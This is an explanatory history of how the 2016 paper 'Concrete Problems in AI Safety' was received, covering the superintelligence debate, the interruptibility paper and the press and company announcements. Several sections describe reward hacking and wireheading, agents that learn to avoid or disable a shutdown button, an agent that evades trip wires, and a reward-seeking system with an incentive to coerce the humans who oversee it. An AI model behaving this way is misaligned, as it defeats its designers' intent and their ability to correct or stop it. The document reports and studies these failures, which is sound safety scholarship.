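# How the 2016 Paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" Was Received

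## The paper and the argument it entered

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is a research paper about accidents in machine learning systems. Six researchers posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 21 June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford University, Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and John Schulman at OpenAI, a nonprofit research company that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others had founded six months earlier. The six defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that emerges from a system's poor design. They listed five research problems related to such accidents, reviewed earlier work on each, and proposed experiments.

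A reader in June 2016 could take this list in two ways. It could look like a rebuke to people who worried about superintelligence (a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans across nearly all fields), implying that the real problems were those of systems like cleaning robots. Or it could look like an extension of that worry, a way to study in present systems the same failures that would be dangerous in a superintelligence. Both readings drew on a dispute that was already about two years old.

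### The five problems

A machine learning program learns its behaviour from examples or experience rather than following rules written by hand, as an ordinary program does. Its designer supplies an objective function, a formula that scores the behaviour, and training adjusts the program to raise the score. The score might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets right, or the share of games won by a program that plays the board game Go. Amodei gave these examples to Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on risks from advanced technology (Conn, 2016). In reinforcement learning, the program (the "agent") acts in an environment and learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. The objective function is then called a reward function. Most of the paper's illustrations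 feature one such agent, an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by where things can go wrong with the robot. Two of them arise because the objective function is wrong.

One of these is avoiding negative side effects. Suppose the robot earns points only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, knocking it over loses the robot no points, so training gives it no reason to go around. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but a room holds many other things. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explores a more general penalty for any disturbance to the surroundings. It suggests testing this in a toy environment where obstacles are randomly rearranged for every run, to see whether an agent learns to avoid obstacles that nobody told it about.

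The other is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the objective function in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make messes to clean. A designer who notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach might reward bleach use and get a robot that pours bleach down the drain. In real cases, an evolutionary algorithm meant to produce a timekeeping circuit had produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby PC, and game-playing agents had won by exploiting glitches. The authors expected more reward hacking as agents and their environments became more complex.

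Scalable oversight concerns an objective function that is right but impractical to evaluate often. The designer wants to know whether the office's user would be happy with the robot's work after inspecting it closely for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the robot has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In the podcast, Amodei described a robot that finds objects that might belong to someone. If it asked about every object, it would never make a mistake, but nobody would buy it, and if it never asked, it would throw out things people wanted to keep. He hoped for a robot that asks a couple of times and then predicts the answers.

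The problem of safe exploration arises during learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions whose results it cannot foresee. The cleaning robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Engineers often write fixed rules to prevent such accidents, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground. This works as long as they can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

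The last problem is robustness to distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from the conditions of training. A robot trained on factory floors may bring harsh chemicals into an office, or wash the office pet with soap. The system often remains confident, which makes the problem worse. Some of the authors had seen this in speech recognisers, which do badly on noisy recordings after training on clean ones, yet assign high confidence to their wrong answers. In Conn's podcast, Amodei, who had by then left Google for OpenAI, also mentioned a notorious failure of Google's photo software, which had labelled people of colour as gorillas.

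None of these examples needs a machine smarter than a person, or one that means any harm.

### The quarrel over superintelligence

The people who had done most to raise the alarm were thinking of much more powerful systems. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. His best-known example, which he also gave in The Week's *Rise of the machines*, is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. Humans could switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, so getting rid of humans serves its goal. Like the robot, this AI has no malice. Its objective leaves out everything except paper clips, much as the robot's left out everything except the box, but the AI is far more capable of acting on its objective.

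Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had made a similar case in a 2008 book chapter. In 2016 MIRI was a small Berkeley nonprofit that worked mostly on the mathematical theory of making very advanced AI safe. Neither man came from machine learning or had a mass audience. Musk, who did have a mass audience, recommended Bostrom's book in a 2014 tweet that called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* lists the tweet with similar warnings from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates.

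According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Musk also gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, at a time when MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each ran on about $1 million a year. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, was then looking for new causes with Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By 2016 their joint venture, the Open Philanthropy Project, was a funder that counted risks from advanced AI among its causes. "Concrete Problems" had ties to several of these organizations. A Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI.

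Many machine learning researchers thought the alarm about AI was misplaced, and some blamed the press. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter that asked for research on gaining AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls, and thousands of people signed it. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that news outlets had turned this mild document into a doomsday warning and kept quoting Musk and Hawking, neither of whom did AI research.

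Andrew Ng gave the sceptics their slogan. He had built AI systems at Google and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, where Amodei had also worked before joining Google. In early 2015 he told the interviewer in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Humanity might colonise Mars some day, he said, and overpopulation there might then be a serious problem, but working on it now would be unproductive. He was still using the comparison at a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He did worry about jobs, and had said so as early as January 2015, according to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015).

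Ng made two claims in his Mars remark. He saw no realistic path from the software of his day to a machine that turns on people, which is a forecast. He also said that the danger, if it existed, was so far off that he did not know how to work on it productively. This second claim is about research, and someone who did not share his confidence about the future could still accept it. A commenter in the 2015 LessWrong thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI) objected that the analogy assumes more than this, since work on Martian overpopulation would be absurd until several other things had happened. The five problems bear mainly on Ng's second claim. If the failures in the cleaning robot and the paper-clip machine have the same source, researchers can start working on the danger now. If they don't, the list is just the sort of practical engineering that Ng would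 have recommended anyway.

Positions between the two camps existed. The same LessWrong commenter summarised a talk by Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research: human-level AI is not near, there will be important issues when it is, and meanwhile people should discuss the matter without acting on it. (This is a stranger's paraphrase of a video, so it should not carry much weight.)

Others argued that worrying about smart machines was itself harmful. On 15 June 2016, six days before "Concrete Problems" appeared, the Edinburgh AI researcher Alan Bundy (2016) argued in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* that the threat comes from machines that are too dumb. In his view, dumb machines can hurt individuals, though not humanity, and worrying about smart ones distracts people from that danger. The example of the robot and the vase fits Bundy's argument well, but reward hacking fits it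 less well, because a more capable agent is better at finding flaws in its reward function.

Conn watched all four public events on AI that the White House held in 2016. She recalled that researchers repeatedly insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues, then described their own work on control, transparency and bias, which she thought would matter for advanced AI as well. She answered Ng's comparison by saying that overpopulation is already a problem, and that if it were solved now, no one would have to solve it later. She is one observer, she names none of the speakers, and her employer had a stake in the question. She also dated the events only to "this summer", so she may have heard some of this after the paper appeared. Still, her account fits with what Ng and Bundy were writing under their own names.

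### The "kill switch" paper

Three weeks before "Concrete Problems", another Google-affiliated paper, "Safely Interruptible Agents", had put AI safety in the news. It was by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, who was also a research associate at MIRI. MIRI announced the paper on 1 June in *New paper* (2016).

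*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, begins with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go out and carry boxes in, which matters more and earns a reward of 1. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. Trying to carry a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. It has treated the interruptions as part of the task, and an agent that does this might also learn to disable the button that interrupts it.

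Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour rather than an event in the world. When a condition for interrupting holds (someone has pressed the button, say), the agent switches to a separate "interruption policy" with probability θ, and otherwise carries on as before. The designers start θ below 1, since an agent stopped every time might never explore enough to learn the task, and then let it rise towards 1. An agent is safely interruptible if, over time, it comes to act as though no interruption will ever happen again. Orseau and Armstrong proved that one standard algorithm, Q-learning, already has this property, because it evaluates an action by the best move available afterwards, whether or not the agent makes that move. Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the move that follows, which may be forced, so it needs a small modification.

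Reporters called this a kill switch or a big red button, and the button appears in the paper's own abstract. A switch is easy to install, but it is hard to train an agent that does not learn to avoid it. eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016), published on 8 June, opened with HAL 9000, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, before reaching the example of the boxes and the rain. Newsweek wrote of advanced machines that ignore commands to turn off and become an "out-of-control rogue agent". The World Economic Forum titled its article *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016). The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) was much drier, and described reinforcement learning agents that overseers can interrupt repeatedly.

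The press was only partly responsible for this. Orseau and Armstrong themselves cite Bostrom's concern that a superintelligent agent may resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They offer the counterexample of an ideal agent, too powerful for any real computer to run, that can still be safely interruptible. Their paper about a warehouse robot therefore deliberately included a theorem about something like superintelligence.

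Reporters still remembered this when the next Google paper arrived. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* (2016), dated 23 June, opened by noting that barely two weeks had passed since news of a "kill switch for rogue AI systems", and closed by citing the Oxford work as a sign of Google's deepening interest in safety. "Concrete Problems" also cites "Safely Interruptible Agents", and its authors thank Orseau, among others, for detailed feedback.

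## What the paper says about accidents and superintelligence

Readers who later disagreed about "Concrete Problems" drew on a few sentences about superintelligence and the definition of an accident that underlies them.

### What counts as an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines "accident" more than once. In the introduction, an accident is unintended, harmful behaviour that emerges when people specify the wrong objective function, are careless about the learning process, or make some other mistake in building a machine learning system. In the overview, it is a case where a designer had a task or objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the deployed system "failed to accomplish that objective in a manner that led to harmful results".

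That last sentence circulates in two wordings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), which compares three of the five problems with real cases and criticises such frameworks for what they leave out, quotes it as saying that the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". The difference is small, but it affects how the sentence applies to a robot that breaks a vase while moving a box. The robot has moved the box, so it has failed at its objective only if the designer's informal objective included leaving the room intact, but the broken vase is harmful and unexpected either way.

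Neither wording limits how capable the system is or how much harm it does, but both exclude deliberate harm because they require that the system failed to do what its designer intended. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists "abuse", where someone uses a machine learning system to attack people, as a separate, related problem, along with privacy, fairness, security, transparency and economic policy. If a criminal trains a program to break into a website and it succeeds, that is not an accident, because the program did what he wanted. But if a machine killed people because someone wrote its objective badly, that would be an accident, even though the word suggests something less serious in ordinary speech.

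Amodei and colleagues then ask where in the process the fault lies, and they name three places:

- The designer wrote the wrong objective function. Maximising it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Negative side effects and reward hacking belong here.
- The designer knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it by asking a person, but cannot afford to do so often. The system extrapolates badly from the few judgments it gets. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
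- The objective is right, and the system would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but it acts on too little data, badly chosen data, or a model too simple for the job. Safe exploration and distributional shift belong here.

Technical progress affects these faults differently. Better learning and more data should reduce the harm from bad beliefs. They may also help when frequent human oversight is impractical, since a better learner needs fewer human judgments, although people still have to make them. They don't fix a wrong objective, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines as a fault that remains even with perfect learning.

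### A robot that covers its camera

A small calculation with invented numbers shows why. The failure is a version of the paper's example of a cleaning robot that closes its eyes.

Suppose an office contains ten messes, and the robot works for ten steps. After each step it loses one point for every mess its camera can see. If it cleans one mess a step, it sees nine after the first step, eight after the second, and so on down to none. Its total is −(9 + 8 + … + 0) = −45. If it covers the camera at the first step, it sees no messes, and its total is 0.

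| What the robot does | Score on messes it sees | Score on messes that exist |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | −100 |
| Cleans one mess a step | −45 | −45 |
| Cleans two messes a step | −20 | −20 |
| Covers its camera at the first step | 0 | −100 |

The designer cares about the last column, where covering the camera is as bad as doing nothing. Training pushes the robot towards the best score in the middle column, where no behaviour can beat 0. Making the robot clean faster doesn't fix this. At two messes a step, it still scores lower by cleaning than by covering the camera, and only a robot that could clean the whole office in one step would score as well. Making it a better learner is likely to make things worse, because a poor learner might never discover the trick and would look well behaved for that reason alone.

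Suppose someone comes in before the fifth step and removes the cover for good. A robot that cleans one mess a step can then do no better than −39 over the remaining six steps. If it could foresee the visit, it would score higher by locking the door. Amodei and colleagues write more generally that where a human is part of the process that delivers the reward, an agent that tampers with its reward has an incentive to "coerce or harm them". Bostrom's paper-clip machine gets rid of humans for much the same reason, since they might switch it off.

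So the same objective function can produce a dirty office or an attack on the cleaner's employer, depending on what the robot is able to do, and one definition covers both. The arithmetic shows which behaviour scores best. It doesn't show how powerful machines will become, whether anyone will build a robot capable of the attack, or whether the attack would succeed. A person could therefore accept every number in the table and still think Bostrom's scenario absurd.

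"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses how reward hacking could become more dangerous as systems become more capable. In simple systems, it says, designers can often correct reward hacking without much harm. An advertising program with a broken feedback loop, for example, loses some revenue until somebody notices. Dangerous reward hacking may require a fairly sophisticated agent, which the paper suggests may explain why so few people had studied the problem and why it would matter in future. One defence it proposes is a trip wire, a weakness that designers plant so that they can catch and stop an agent that exploits it. The paper adds that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trip wire and avoid it, while still doing less obvious harm elsewhere. This concern seems to be about systems more capable than an office cleaning robot of 2016.

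### The "extreme scenarios" passage

The lines that look most like a rebuke are in the introduction, where Amodei and colleagues observe that much public discussion of accidents has highlighted "extreme scenarios such as the risk of misspecified objective functions in superintelligent agents". They think "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents". Citing two critics, they add that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

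*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treats the superintelligence scenario as an extreme example of an accident, and so as part of its subject. The phrase "need not" is weaker than "should not", and "can lead" allows that some discussions of the scenario go well. The paper's complaint is that these discussions can be speculative and imprecise. It gives no opinion on whether a superintelligent agent with a bad objective is likely, or would be dangerous.

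The next two sentences of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" are less dismissive of the extreme scenarios. The first says it is "usually most productive" to frame accident risk in terms of practical issues with modern techniques, and adds in parentheses that these issues are often quite general. The second says the "fundamental challenges" in the paper are expected to become increasingly important as AI becomes more capable. Someone who thought the extreme scenarios were simply silly would have little reason to add either the parenthesis or the second sentence.

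Still, the passage is easy to read as dismissive. "Extreme" can mean "far-fetched" as well as "at the end of the range", and "unnecessarily speculative" is a criticism. Google went further in its announcement, calling earlier discussion "hypothetical and speculative".

There is a reasonable argument for the complaint. Any forecast relies on simplified models of the world, and each simplification introduces some error. These errors build up as the forecast reaches further ahead, until more thought or computing power doesn't help much. An argument about what a machine will do in thirty years is vulnerable to this in a way that an experiment with vases is not. But work on an extreme subject can still be precise. Orseau and Armstrong's result about an impossibly powerful ideal agent was a theorem, which is precise whether or not it is useful. The complaint applies better to verbal scenarios about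 superintelligence than to mathematics about it.

### The critics in the citation

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the extreme scenario. Opinion on the book was divided. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, called it a seminal contribution to the study of catastrophic risk and safe AI design, and complained that Bostrom's ideas were often mischaracterised. The paper also cites two critics of discussing such scenarios, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Neil Lawrence, whose 2016 discussion of the same book appears in the reference list.

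*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014) is much more hostile than the sentence that cites it. Davis praised Bostrom's opening chapters as the best survey he had seen of the routes to superhuman intelligence, but he attacked the assumptions behind the rest. He argued that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow almost without limit, although nobody has a useful measure of it even across animals. He also objected to the assumption that much greater intelligence brings correspondingly greater power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and people to a person and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse. He added that speed doesn't settle the matter, since a slower machine can do whatever a faster one does if people are willing to wait.

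These objections are mainly about how great the danger is, and only partly about how precisely people discuss it. Davis comes closest to complaining about imprecision when he says that Bostrom gives no date for superintelligence and does not commit to a probability. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replied that Davis had attacked stronger claims than Bostrom made, since Bostrom never says that a generally intelligent machine would be easy to build or that intelligence can be infinite.

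Even Davis granted that a general artificial intelligence is "potentially dangerous". He said he had no objection to restrictions that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence, though he saw no need for them to affect research in the foreseeable future. But he rejected the idea that people must accept almost omnipotent machines as part of their future and work out how to make them good.

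"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Davis but treats making a machine behave well as a much harder problem than he did. Davis held that understanding ordinary human ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. He suggested instructing the machine to do nothing that a chosen group of admirable dead people would mostly have seriously disapproved of. He chose dead people so that the machine could not manipulate their preferences. He wrote that if a machine can understand human morality, it is hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to follow that morality. The camera example suggests the difficulty, since a robot whose score depends only on what the camera sees could know that the office is dirty and gain nothing by acting on that knowledge.

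Amodei and colleagues consider a related objection, that wrong objectives merely reflect the incompetence of individual designers. They answer that the mistakes seem to have general causes, such as a robot's imperfect view of what it is supposed to change, which make it hard for anyone to choose the right objective. They also differ from Davis on the off switch, which he thought "very easily done" by putting a device inside the robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power on a signal. They call shutdown "an interesting problem in its own right" and cite Orseau and Armstrong.

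"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" adopts Davis's complaint about speculation but spends much of its length on a problem he thought fairly easy, so the citation cannot mean that the authors accepted his whole case. But a reader who followed the reference without reading the paper's later sections would find a senior computer scientist arguing that Bostrom was wrong, and could reasonably suppose that the authors agreed.

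### The futurists and the larger accidents

Near the end, "Concrete Problems" surveys other groups that had worked on AI safety. It puts Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI under the heading "Futurist Community", which sets them at some distance from machine learning. It says that the Future of Humanity Institute has studied how future AI systems might learn or carry out humanity's preferences. It says that MIRI has studied safety issues that may arise in very advanced AI, including, "albeit at a more philosophical level", some that the paper also discusses. According to the paper, neither group has focused much on modern machine learning.

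This is probably a put-down to some extent. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" makes nearly the same remark about engineers who work on systems that interact with the physical world, directly after praising them for formally verifying the aircraft collision avoidance system used across the United States. It says that their work, too, has not focused much on modern machine learning. The paper was meant to fill that gap, and it describes both groups by how far their work is from it.

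"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also draws on the work of futurists. Its section on side effects credits Armstrong's informal 2012 discussion of "low impact agents", and it lists wireheading, where an agent tampers with the mechanism that delivers its reward, among MIRI's topics. Two of the six authors had written about safety before, Steinhardt in a 2015 essay called "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems" and Christiano in a series called "AI Control". The authors say these writings inspired parts of the paper, and a footnote traces much of the section on scalable oversight to an essay in Christiano's series.

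The acknowledgements are consistent with this picture but add little to it. Besides Taylor of MIRI, they list Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Daniel Dewey, whose work the paper cites as an example of that institute's research. They list many more people in machine learning, including Shane Legg of DeepMind and Peter Norvig of Google. Being thanked for comments shows only that someone was consulted, and several of these people would have disagreed with one another about superintelligence.

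Amodei and colleagues are most explicit about the long term when they contrast their approach with the futurists'. They expect the empirical study of practical problems to help against many kinds of risk, "both short- and long-term". People can pursue this research without predicting whether superintelligence will come, because it makes better robots either way, and if superintelligence does come, they will already have practised on the same kinds of failure.

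"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concludes that small accidents seem "a very concrete threat" because machine learning may soon control industrial processes and health systems. It argues that these accidents are worth preventing for their own sake and because they could cause a justified loss of trust. It calls the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge", but considers it prudent to develop an approach to safety that stays relevant as autonomous systems become more powerful. It grants that engineers have handled many present problems with ad hoc fixes, but argues that the trend towards fully autonomous systems calls for a more unified approach.

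The paper uses "concrete" in two slightly different senses. In the introduction, it describes problems that are "ready for experimentation today", as opposed to vague ones. In the conclusion, it describes a threat, as opposed to something like a remote or uncertain one. A reader who takes the title in the second sense will think it implies that other people's problems are less real, when in the first sense it means only that researchers can start work.

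### Method and substance

Critics of people who worry about superintelligence can argue that the danger is unreal, or too small or distant to matter. They can also argue that speculating about the danger is a poor way to make progress, whatever its size. The forecast in Ng's remark about Mars was an argument of the first kind.

To make that rebuke, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have had to say that superintelligent agents are implausible, or that the failures of small systems have no bearing on large ones. It says neither, and its expectation that the same challenges will grow with AI's capabilities is a reason to doubt the second claim. It comes closest to the first when it remarks that larger accidents are hard to gauge, but that is equally a reason to doubt anyone who is confident there will be none. It does criticize method explicitly, in the phrases "unnecessarily speculative"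 and "lack precision", and more mildly when it contrasts philosophical with empirical work.

The view that the paper's account of accidents extends to superintelligence rests on its definition of accidents, which has no upper limit, on the phrase "both short- and long-term", and on its stated hope for an approach that stays relevant to more powerful systems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) assumes this view. It introduces the paper's five problems as problems "for current and future AI" in a passage on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

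This reading is compatible with the rebuke of method, since someone can think a danger is real and also think that others are studying it badly. On the wording alone, the most natural account is that "Concrete Problems" extends the worry and criticises how other people had pursued it. The criticism still matters, because a funder persuaded that experiments on present systems were a better route than MIRI's mathematics might give its money elsewhere without having changed its mind about superintelligence.

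The abstract mentions neither superintelligence nor its critics. It ends by saying that the paper will consider how to think productively about the safety of "forward-looking applications of AI".

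## How Google and OpenAI announced the paper

Google and OpenAI each announced "Concrete Problems" in a short blog post. Olah (2016) wrote Google's post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. Christiano and Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote OpenAI's, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016). Only Google's post included criticism of earlier discussion of AI safety.

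Christiano and Brockman signed OpenAI's post, which is slightly odd because the paper lists Christiano at Berkeley and Brockman was not one of its authors. Schulman, the only one of the six authors listed at OpenAI, did not sign it. They wrote that Google Brain researchers had led the work. Olah called it a collaboration among scientists at four institutions and did not say that Google had led it, although he and Amodei, both at Google Brain, are the two authors whom the paper credits with equal contributions.

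OpenAI's post is dated 21 June and Google's 22 June, yet both present the paper as that day's news. The difference may be due to time zones. Nothing in either post suggests that one company was responding to the other.

### Two versions of the same list

Both posts go through the five problems with an example or two for each.

| Problem, in Google's order | Google's example | OpenAI's example | Place in OpenAI's list |
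|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | A robot should move an object without breaking anything, though nobody has programmed a penalty for each kind of damage | 3 |
| Reward hacking | The robot covers messes with something it can't see through | An agent that should minimise dirty surfaces avoids looking for them, or makes new ones to clean | 4 |
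| Scalable oversight | A system that learns from human feedback annoys people by asking too often | An agent tries to clean a room as the user would like, but feedback is rare and visible dirt has to stand in for it | 5 |
| Safe exploration | The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | An agent should learn its way around without ever falling off a ledge | 1 |
| Distributional shift | Habits from a factory floor may not be safe enough for an office | An image classifier should show uncertainty about new kinds of images | 2 |

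Olah listed the problems in the paper's order. Christiano and Brockman moved the last two to the top of OpenAI's list without giving a reason. Amodei and colleagues had found a sizable body of earlier work on those two problems, but described their own ideas about wrong objectives as preliminary. A machine learning researcher reading OpenAI's list would therefore meet familiar problems before stranger ones, such as an agent that fools its own senses.

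The examples also suit different readers. Olah's robot example requires no knowledge of machine learning. The LessWrong link post *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety* reproduced his text, and one commenter liked that the failures were unlike those in a Terminator film, because this might lead some people to discuss them more seriously. Christiano and Brockman wrote about reward functions and data distributions, and apparently expected their readers to know these terms.

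Olah's versions are milder than the paper's. Amodei and colleagues asked whether the robot could avoid knocking over the vase without someone listing everything it should not disturb. Olah left out the condition that no one provides such a list, which is the hard part of the problem, but OpenAI's post kept it. Neither post mentions the paper's suggestion that the robot might hide from people so that they can't tell it about new messes.

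Shortening a list explains some of this, but not the change to the factory example. Habits from a factory floor "may be outright dangerous in an office" in the paper's wording, which the trade site The Robot Report reproduced that month, but "may not be safe enough" in Google's post.

Olah also never used the word "accident", the paper's central term. He wrote of "challenges" and "risks", and of systems that should work "as intended". Christiano and Brockman used "accident" in their second paragraph and explained that preventing accidents means ensuring that AI systems do what people want. They added that the gap between what people care about and easy approximations of it is an important source of accident risk. Their explanation, like the paper's definition, sets no limit on how capable a system can be, but neither post mentions superintelligence, so readers had to infer that it was covered.

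### Earlier work

Olah wrote that possible risks had received much public attention, but that "most previous discussion has been very hypothetical and speculative". Amodei and colleagues had warned only that invoking extreme scenarios can make discussions needlessly speculative. Olah turned this warning into a criticism of most earlier discussion, without mentioning extreme scenarios or naming anyone he was criticizing.

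Olah can't have meant everybody, because near the end of the post he said that machine learning researchers had already thought "quite a bit" about most of the five problems. Together the two remarks suggest that the public had speculated while researchers thought about the problems. Olah did not say which group included Bostrom and MIRI, who had worked on some of the same problems outside machine learning. A reader who knew them mainly from newspaper articles about killer robots would probably have counted them among the speculators.

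But in the same post, Olah called the five problems "forward thinking, long-term research questions", minor today but important for future systems, which makes the post harder to read as a rebuke. Ng had argued that researchers could not yet do anything productive about a far-off danger, whereas Olah was asking them to work now on problems that he expected to matter mostly later. He also went against Bundy's advice to attend to today's dumb machines. He complained that people had discussed the future without grounding their concerns in real machine learning research, but he did not object to their thinking about it.

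Christiano and Brockman saw a growing focus on safety in the machine learning community, and they criticised nobody. Their example was the "kill switch" paper by Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute. The choice is a little surprising, because OpenAI was crediting a company owned by Google's parent, and because "Concrete Problems" lists the Future of Humanity Institute among the futurists, while Christiano and Brockman treated the paper as part of the machine learning community's work.

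OpenAI's post also puts "wireheading" beside "reward hacking" in the heading for that problem. Wireheading, the older term, alludes to experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. In AI research it means tampering with whatever delivers the reward, such as when a board-game program alters the sensor that counts the score. Amodei and colleagues call reward hacking a generalisation of wireheading. The broader term also covers the robot that pours bleach down the drain, which scores well without altering its sensors.

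People who thought about very capable machines already used the older word. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* lists a talk on 10 June by Tom Everitt of the Australian National University, who asked how to design good goals for "arbitrarily intelligent agents". He argued that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents because they have an incentive to manipulate the reward sensor. He proposed an agent that treats reward as evidence about what it should value, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive. OpenAI's heading, unlike Google's post, would have shown someone who had heard that talk that the dirty surfaces and the arbitrarily intelligent agents were part of one problem.

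Christiano and Brockman were more concerned with the many machine learning researchers who, they wrote, had wondered how much safety research anyone could do today. Ng had much the same doubt, and in their post they answered it without discussing his forecast. They conceded that many of the problems were not new, but said the paper's contribution was to explore them in the context of cutting-edge systems.

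The companies accordingly differed in what they asked of readers. Olah wrote that Google was eager to continue collaborating with other research groups, but he made no specific request. OpenAI hoped the problems would inspire more people to work on safety, at OpenAI or elsewhere, and invited readers to get in touch about future papers. OpenAI was new and needed researchers, so the invitation was also a way to recruit them.

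### The safety tasks in OpenAI Gym

To show that the problems were "very practical", Christiano and Brockman noted that some were already making their way into OpenAI Gym, a toolkit of training environments that OpenAI had released that spring. Each environment is a simulated task, such as a video game. Sharing environments lets researchers compare how different algorithms score on the same task.

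A safety environment deliberately includes an opportunity for an accident. Amodei and colleagues suggested one based on Atari games, in which the agent sees its true reward only a few times and otherwise relies on the score displayed on the screen. The designers can let the agent alter the displayed score without changing the real one. Researchers can then run a version of the covered-camera example and measure whether the agent has learned to play and keeps raising the real score, or has learned to cheat and raises only the displayed one.

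OpenAI did not say in its post who built the Gym tasks, but they very probably came out of a colloquium that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute ran at MIRI's offices in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June. In its July 2016 newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, MIRI reported that participants had built AI safety environments for OpenAI's Gym, and asked for help making more and running experiments on the existing ones. The colloquium ended four days before OpenAI's post, and Christiano had spoken there on 2 June about training an aligned reinforcement learning agent, meaning one that pursues what people want. Neither OpenAI nor MIRI states outright that these were the tasks in the post, so the link is inferred from the subject, the dates and Christiano's presence.

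If it is right, OpenAI's best evidence that the problems were practical came from an event run by two of the groups that "Concrete Problems" lists under "Futurist Community". The programme fits this. MIRI describes a focus on technical questions that "appear tractable today", which is close to the paper's own test of being ready for experiment. Everitt spoke about wireheading, and Armstrong about AI designed to have little effect on the world, which is the problem of side effects. The second week covered systems that meet data unlike their training data, and its topics included human oversight, listed under Christiano's name. Together these cover four of the paper's five problems, though the colloquium also had talks on provability logic and other subjects far from the paper's example of a cleaning robot.

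The tasks were only a start, and the field still had no comprehensive set of safety environments in 2017. They are separate from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite for agents that must respect safety constraints during training.

### Eric Schmidt's June

Google's blog post appeared during a series of public statements about AI by Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He had been dismissing fears of runaway machines for some time. In March he told an audience at Columbia University that such fears were the stuff of movies, according to Roberts (2016), in *Google's Schmidt Says Computers Not a Threat to Humans or Jobs*.

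Schmidt said it again in early June at a conference in Stockholm, when someone asked him about Hawking's and Musk's warnings. According to Business Insider's *Eric Schmidt dismissed the AI fears raised by Stephen Hawking*, he replied that both men were brilliant but neither was a computer scientist. He pointed out that Musk had put money into OpenAI, which was promoting "precisely AI of the kind we are describing". He asked whether humans wouldn't notice if computers became smart enough to want to destroy them because of some bug, and start turning the computers off. The machines would then have to race from one computer to the next to escape, a scenario he called "a movie".

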